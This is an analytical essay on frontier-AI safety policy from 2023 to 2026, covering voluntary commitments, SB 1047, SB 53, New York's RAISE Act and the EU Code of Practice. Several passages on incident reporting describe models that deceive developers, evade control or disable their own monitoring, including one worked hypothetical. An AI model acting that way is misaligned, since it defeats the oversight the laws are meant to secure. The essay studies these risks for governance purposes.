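The Biden administration started with eight voluntary commitments, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made in July 2023. These included testing models for dangers with inside and outside experts, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, but they set no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance. The Trump administration took a similar approach in September 2026, when six companies signed an accord that Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

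Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, did create a legal duty. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests.

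The order did not let officials stop a model that did badly on those tests, or expressly require companies to run them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025. President Trump revoked the order that day, his first back in office, though the voluntary commitments remained in place.

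At an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising the risk of serious harm from frontier AI. The declaration created no duties for developers. Britain and the United States announced the institutes that became UK AISI and CAISI, and several companies agreed to let governments test models before release.

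At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that came closer to a limit. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments and others, and also judged whether a model had crossed them.

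### An if-then commitment, step by step

The frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments. The Carnegie primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

The developer first names the tripwire, in this case the ability to help a non-expert make and release a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky defines this more precisely by imagining a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The model has the ability if its advice would give that person more than, say, a 10 percent chance of success.

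Next the developer tests for it. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build the weapon, but they can give them laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

A model that does badly on questions much easier than the real task is unlikely to manage the task itself. If it does well, the developer knows only that a harder test is needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later proposed "limit evals" for this stage, the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. In one of them, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Even then, the model may do badly only because the testers prompted it badly.

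For these reasons the developer needs a safety margin. In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic measured the margin in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. The company would test its models at every fourfold increase, and aimed to set its warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

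Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the alarm level is 100. At 99 units the company tests the model and finds nothing. If it tests again after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, the model has passed the alarm level but is still well below 600. If it waits for an eightfold increase, the next test comes at 792 units, when the model is already dangerous. The margin therefore has to be larger than the gap between tests. Setting it also requires a correct estimate of how ability grows with computation, but dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably, which is the first of the three problems that Anderljung and colleagues describe.

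When a test triggers a warning, the developer must have safeguards ready against both misuse and theft of the model's weights. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, and the developer counts them as sufficient only if a "red team" of testers fails to get past them. Theft matters because a thief could undo the training that makes the model refuse.

If either safeguard is missing, the developer pauses until it is ready. The early policies differed in how firmly they committed developers to pausing. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. Google DeepMind said it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which gave it an alternative to stopping.

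Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would write for themselves. He saw the commitments as a way to try out the tests and safeguards first, and thought the practices might be ready for regulation in about two years, which would have been late 2026.

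### Whether the companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the White House commitments. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

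The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' promises were closer to what they were already doing.

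The scores were lowest in the areas where a failure could be most dangerous. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks listed in the commitment. Only these two had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps to market them.

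A company may have kept a promise and still scored low, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and there may be good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Some high scores are generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because several of them made no models that generate either and still received full marks. The study measures how much an outsider could confirm 17 months after the first signatures, which was about half of what companies had promised on average, and very little for the security of model weights.

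In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published an *AI Safety Index* that rated seven developers on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The index covers safety practice in general, so a poor grade does not necessarily mean that a developer broke a promise.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians said Google had violated the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing a safety report only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to be open about how they carry out their promises, but the text sets no deadline, so the dispute could not be settled from its wording.

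### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop, but withdrew it in February 2026. A new version of its policy, in force from 24 February, relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

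The company reasoned that the world would be no safer if it stopped while others continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the new policy, the company argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

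Critics saw the change as proof that a company will keep such a promise only while doing so requires little sacrifice. The newsletter Transformer titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was understandable, but he took it as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that, without fixed tripwires, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

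Karnofsky had foreseen the problem in 2024 and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause. He quoted wording from METR that would let a developer continue if others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models, but only after it had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. The developer would also have to tell the authorities and its own staff that its work was no longer safe.

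A test based on having a significant lead is much easier to escape. If two developers are level, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a single company, but every other developer can use it too, and then nobody stops. A law could prevent that by making all of them stop at the same point. An American law would bind only companies within its reach, and those companies could still make Anthropic's argument about their competitors in China.

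## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the industry's case against it

Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have forbidden companies to use or release the largest AI models if the models posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, although they had already promised the White House they would test their models for dangers.

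### What the final text required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The bill was aimed at models that companies had yet to build, since the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

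Before training began, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model, how the tests accounted for changes other people might later make to it, and when the developer would shut it down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

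Further duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill defined critical harm as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
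- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent these harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, a developer could not have released the model or used it, whereas rules that apply only to release would let a company keep a dangerous model for its own work.

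From 2026 the developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit. It would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights and unrequested behaviour by the model. The operator of a data-centre cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full theoretical speed would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

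The bill did not require developers to get a licence. The developer judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if that computation cost $100 million. A court could impose these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no such condition on injunctions, so a judge might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt.

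### What the legislature took out

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two rounds of amendments in August alone. Much of the criticism, including the most detailed critique, concerned earlier drafts. That critique was a letter of 2 August from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024). The committee's analysis and the letter show what changed in the bill.

| Subject | June and July drafts | Final text |
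|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency writes rules, which a nine-member board approves |
| Officer's statement about risk | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Shutdown | Any covered model | Only models the developer controls |
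| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 FLOP at any cost | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |
| Court orders | Could include deleting the model | Injunctions, with no mention of deletion |
| Prices | Developers and data centres publish uniform price schedules | No such duty |

Some amendments made the bill stricter. In June the committee removed an exemption that let developers declare their own models safe, and the final text brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

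Anthropic had asked for several of the changes that weakened the bill. On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition the same day.

### Computation as a measure of danger

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) argued that the bill's definition, based on computation and cost, would burden large models that were harmless and ignore cheaper ones that were harmful. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, made the fullest scholarly case. Hooker argued that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date because better data and methods let small models overtake larger ones, and because a model can gain ability after training by using tools or doing more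 computation for each answer.

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the threshold would soon cover startups, because the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. It pointed to American export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would now cover a smartphone. But the firm's evidence about startups was weak. It cited companies that had raised more than $100 million, whereas the bill counted only the cost of computation for a single model. It also counted three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that applied only to fine-tuning models the bill already covered.

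The committee answered the general objection with a provision that would have let a state agency raise or lower the compute threshold from 2027 as evidence came in. A threshold based on a model's abilities could not have replaced the compute threshold, because several of the bill's duties began before there was a model to test.

Events soon supported Hooker. On 12 September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that improved its answers by working on them for longer. The computation a model uses while answering did not count towards the bill's threshold. In December DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

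6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about one-thirtieth of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that R1 matched o1 on several math and coding tests. Even within one company, more computation no longer reliably meant a better model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5.

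The $100 million condition would have become outdated even faster than the compute threshold. With Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. Training a model with that much compute would cost $112 million at $2 an hour, so the bill would apply, but a drop to $1.50 an hour would cut the cost to $84 million and exempt the same model. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the dollar figure, which would have risen with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this and said the legislature might have to amend the law.

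The objection is therefore a strong argument against the definition of a covered model, especially the cost condition, but a much weaker one against the duties themselves. If cheap models fall outside the rules, that is a reason to widen them, and large models may still be dangerous. However, wider rules would cover more small companies, which many of the same critics opposed.

### Answering for other people's misuse

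In a June letter, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its millions of users will do with it. He wrote that the bill would in effect make developers liable for situations they weren't equipped to prevent (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*). The California Chamber of Commerce compared this to blaming the maker of a sound engine for whatever dangerous vehicle somebody later builds around it. Critics would rather punish the person who does the harm. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

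Sherman added that the bill required companies to meet standards nobody had written. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as writing that "there are no existing benchmarks" for such safety tests. In August, House Science Committee Democrats similarly called the standards and evaluations that the bill relied on "significantly underdeveloped".

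The final text was milder than the engine comparison suggests, because a developer was not automatically liable for a disaster. If a terrorist planned an attack using a covered model that only repeated what an ordinary person could find elsewhere, the bill did not count the harm. If the model gave decisive new help, a court would consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk, whether it had followed its own protocol, and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company that had skipped its tests would probably lose, while one that had tested as carefully as its best rivals would have a good defence.

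Criminal law is also a poor substitute for such a duty. It can punish a terrorist who survives the attack, but it gives the developer no reason to run a test beforehand, and often only the developer can run one. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, replied that the harms were "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be adopted before there is one to cite as evidence.

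Sherman's point about missing standards is harder to answer. Without agreed tests, a court would have had to decide what reasonable care meant partly from what other developers did. If they all tested badly, an average developer would have looked careful. The catch-all category of "other grave harms" made the duty even vaguer. Companies could more easily have predicted what the bill's recording, audit and reporting clauses required, and the misuse objection barely applies to those clauses.

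### Models with published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use and modify it. Opponents said no developer could therefore promise that an open model would stay safe, so a company facing fines would stop publishing its most capable ones. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that startups would suffer most, because many build on open models they could never afford to train.

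This objection united academics with the industry. CalChamber (2024) reported opposition from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Fortune (2024) listed Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun among the critics. In an August essay, Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its maker might have to shut it down. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open software, shared the bill's goals but thought it needed changes to avoid harming their community.

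Li's fear about shutdowns does not apply to the final text, whose shutdown requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control. The duty to guard against dangerous modifications was a bigger problem, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection admitted. OpenAI had said a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked figure for GPT-4's training was 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would remain responsible until somebody had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computation in the bill's main threshold. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that any developer could guarantee safety across that range.

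The August amendments made this even less clear. Read literally, the final definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude almost everything that hobbyists and small companies do. But the developer's protocol still had to cover all modifications, and a court might have decided that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm, so a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not have been sure of its legal position.

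The bill would have let a developer publish a model's weights if testing showed that the model could not cause a critical harm even after hostile fine-tuning. Otherwise it would have amounted to a ban on releasing them, because no available safeguard would survive publication. Wiener said that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. The bill would not have done so in 2024, since even Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, had used only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in training, below the bill's threshold of 10^26. But if training compute grew fourfold a year, Llama 3.1's successor would have passed the threshold within about nine months.

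The net benefit of a ban on publishing dangerous weights depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months, but it used a different index, so the gap may have narrowed less than those figures suggest. A short gap strengthens the case for testing open models, because they acquire dangerous abilities soon after closed ones do. It also makes a state law less useful, since many of the strongest open models now come from China. Meta has become more cautious. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

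### Compliance costs and innovation

OpenAI (2024) said the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It devoted most of its letter to arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models instead of the states. Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to Korte and Gardiner. Andreessen Horowitz gave the most specific account of how the bill would hurt innovation. It said that large companies already employ many lawyers, whereas startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, who would tell them to list every imaginable risk in reports that would cost a lot and reveal little.

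Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. He had also told the investors that the laboratories had already agreed to safety measures in the White House commitments, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The bill's tests should have added little cost for laboratories that were keeping those promises, unless the promises required less than they had seemed to.

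Because the bill never took effect, nobody could measure what it cost. The nearest official estimate comes from a different kind of rule, the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed it in 2021, it estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have them verified, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The share would probably be lower for a frontier model, because much of the work does not grow with the size of the training run. Safety work costing $5 million is 5 percent of a $100 million run but 0.5 percent of a $1 billion one, so the burden would have been proportionally heaviest for a company just above the threshold.

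Studies of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give critics better evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European startups with American ones. It found that after the law took effect in May 2018, the weekly number of investment deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It found that the law led to the removal of about a third of them, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half.

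These are large effects, but the privacy law applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including a student with one app. SB 1047 exempted any developer whose model cost less than $100 million to train, so the studies support the critics less directly. Startups could still have been hurt by losing access to open models, so the cost objection largely depends on the objection about published weights.

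Companies might also have left the state or withheld their products. House Science Committee Democrats called this "a real risk" and noted that Meta was already withholding an advanced model from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz added that Apple was delaying AI features there. But Apple's dispute was over competition law, and it released the features in the EU the following spring. Wiener maintained that the bill would bind developers wherever they were based, in which case moving to Texas would not exempt them. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, because the draft never said that a developer had to do business in California to be covered, and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The legislature could have fixed that with one sentence applying the law to any company that offered a covered model to Californians.

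### The veto and the next bill

Newsom (2024) based his veto mainly on the first objection. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

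DeepSeek's models soon made the first point look stronger. The second fits medical or hiring software better than a model that can help design a weapon. That ability is dangerous wherever the model is used, including in an ordinary chat window, so a rule based on the setting would miss it.

The governor rejected two of the industry's other arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote, but he wanted the rules to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

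He appointed a working group to gather that evidence. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no bill but recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. It also found that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since the group's draft in March.

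Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the $100 million condition with a revenue test for the heavier duties. This protected small companies without exempting a model merely because chips had become cheaper, although a model like DeepSeek's would still fall below the compute threshold. The new bill dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which removed most of the objection about other people's misuse. It also dropped the shutdown requirement, which had alarmed open-source developers, and the yearly audit.

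The legislature made other concessions during drafting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that it cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature also let companies give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. It kept whistleblower protection but removed it for contractors. The large companies had barely mentioned SB 1047's whistleblower protection in their letters, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

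The opposition softened as a result. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called SB 1047 beyond repair, said it would oppose the new bill unless the legislature amended it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. A developer that found an unreasonable risk in its own model would now have to disclose more about how it handled such risks, but California law would not forbid it from releasing the model.

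## 2025: disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

In the second half of 2025, three governments made safety frameworks, which had been voluntary, a legal requirement. The European Union's rules for the most capable models took effect in August, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Under all three, a developer writes its own safety policy and can be penalized for not following it.

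### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, those with revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. These include how the developer decides which abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

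A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

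The law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, but the developer must then follow what it publishes. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It sends confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

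Smaller developers that train a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP have lighter duties. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. But the section on fines mentions only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach". The duty of reasonable care from SB 1047 remains only in the opening findings, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

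### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

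Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the bill's ban on release. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law almost word for word, with the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

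New York's act adds an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Unlike California's law, the act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

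### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act gives little detail on how companies should carry out its duties on testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports. The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to supply that detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

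The Code requires much more testing than the American laws do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. Their evaluation methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. As well as testing for listed dangers, they must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must also bring in independent evaluators or justify not using them.

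Next the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria, usually measurable tiers of model ability, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before it goes ahead with development, sale or use.

By the time the model goes on sale, the company must give the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considered the risks acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. If the company has supplied an interim version and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may send the full report up to 15 business days late, so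 customers may be using the model before officials have most of the evidence.

### What companies must report, and when

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any size, with some relief for smaller firms |
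| Testing | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | State-of-the-art evaluations of each systemic risk |
| Publication | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Reportable incident | Injury or death from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
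| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it happened, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

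Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU deadlines come from the Code. Companies that have not signed it must still report incidents under Article 55 of the Act (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance), but the Act sets no specific deadline and requires only that they report without undue delay.

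The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody has yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the theft becomes reportable only once it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. The Code counts the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and allows five days to report it. Under the two American laws, officials avoid receiving many minor reports, but they also don't receive the warning while they might still be able to prevent an attack.

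The two states require one kind of report before anybody is harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer decides whether the risk is materially higher, so a company that would rather not report could conclude that it isn't.

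When the reporting period starts can also make a large difference. Suppose an engineer finds records on 1 March which strongly suggest that a model disabled its own monitoring, and the company confirms it on 20 March. In New York, the records would probably support a reasonable belief on 1 March, so the report would be due on 4 March. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. If discovery means confirmation, the report would be due on 4 April.

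Each reporting deadline starts only after somebody at the company has noticed a possible incident. The American laws require developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical incidents, but set no minimum for how hard they must look. The Code comes closer to a duty to detect, because signatories must monitor their models after release and check police reports, the press and incident databases for harm that their models may have caused. The Code explains that companies need to keep track beforehand because the relevant records may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. How these deadlines would have worked in practice depends on the incidents of 2025 and 2026, some of which developers noticed late.

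### Holding companies to their own promises

Under the common design, legislators do not have to choose tests that may be obsolete in a year, and a company can't easily complain that its own rules are unworkable. The design also addresses the main weakness of the Seoul promises, which was that nobody could enforce them. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

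But it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promises to stop training at a certain level of danger can be fined for continuing, but it is almost impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Companies may also change their frameworks. To withdraw a pledge like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, a developer would only have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's Code requires frameworks to be state of the art, which somewhat limits a company's freedom to weaken its own.

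The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity ability. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with the capacity to work on its own over long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

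Under SB 53, only the attorney general can take such a claim to court. A judge would then have to decide what the company meant by its own wording, and the company would know far more about the model than anyone else. Clearer drafting would help, but a developer that benefits from vague wording has little reason to write more clearly.

The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due only from 1 January 2027. New York's will follow a year later. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether SB 53's reporting system works, almost a year after the law took effect.

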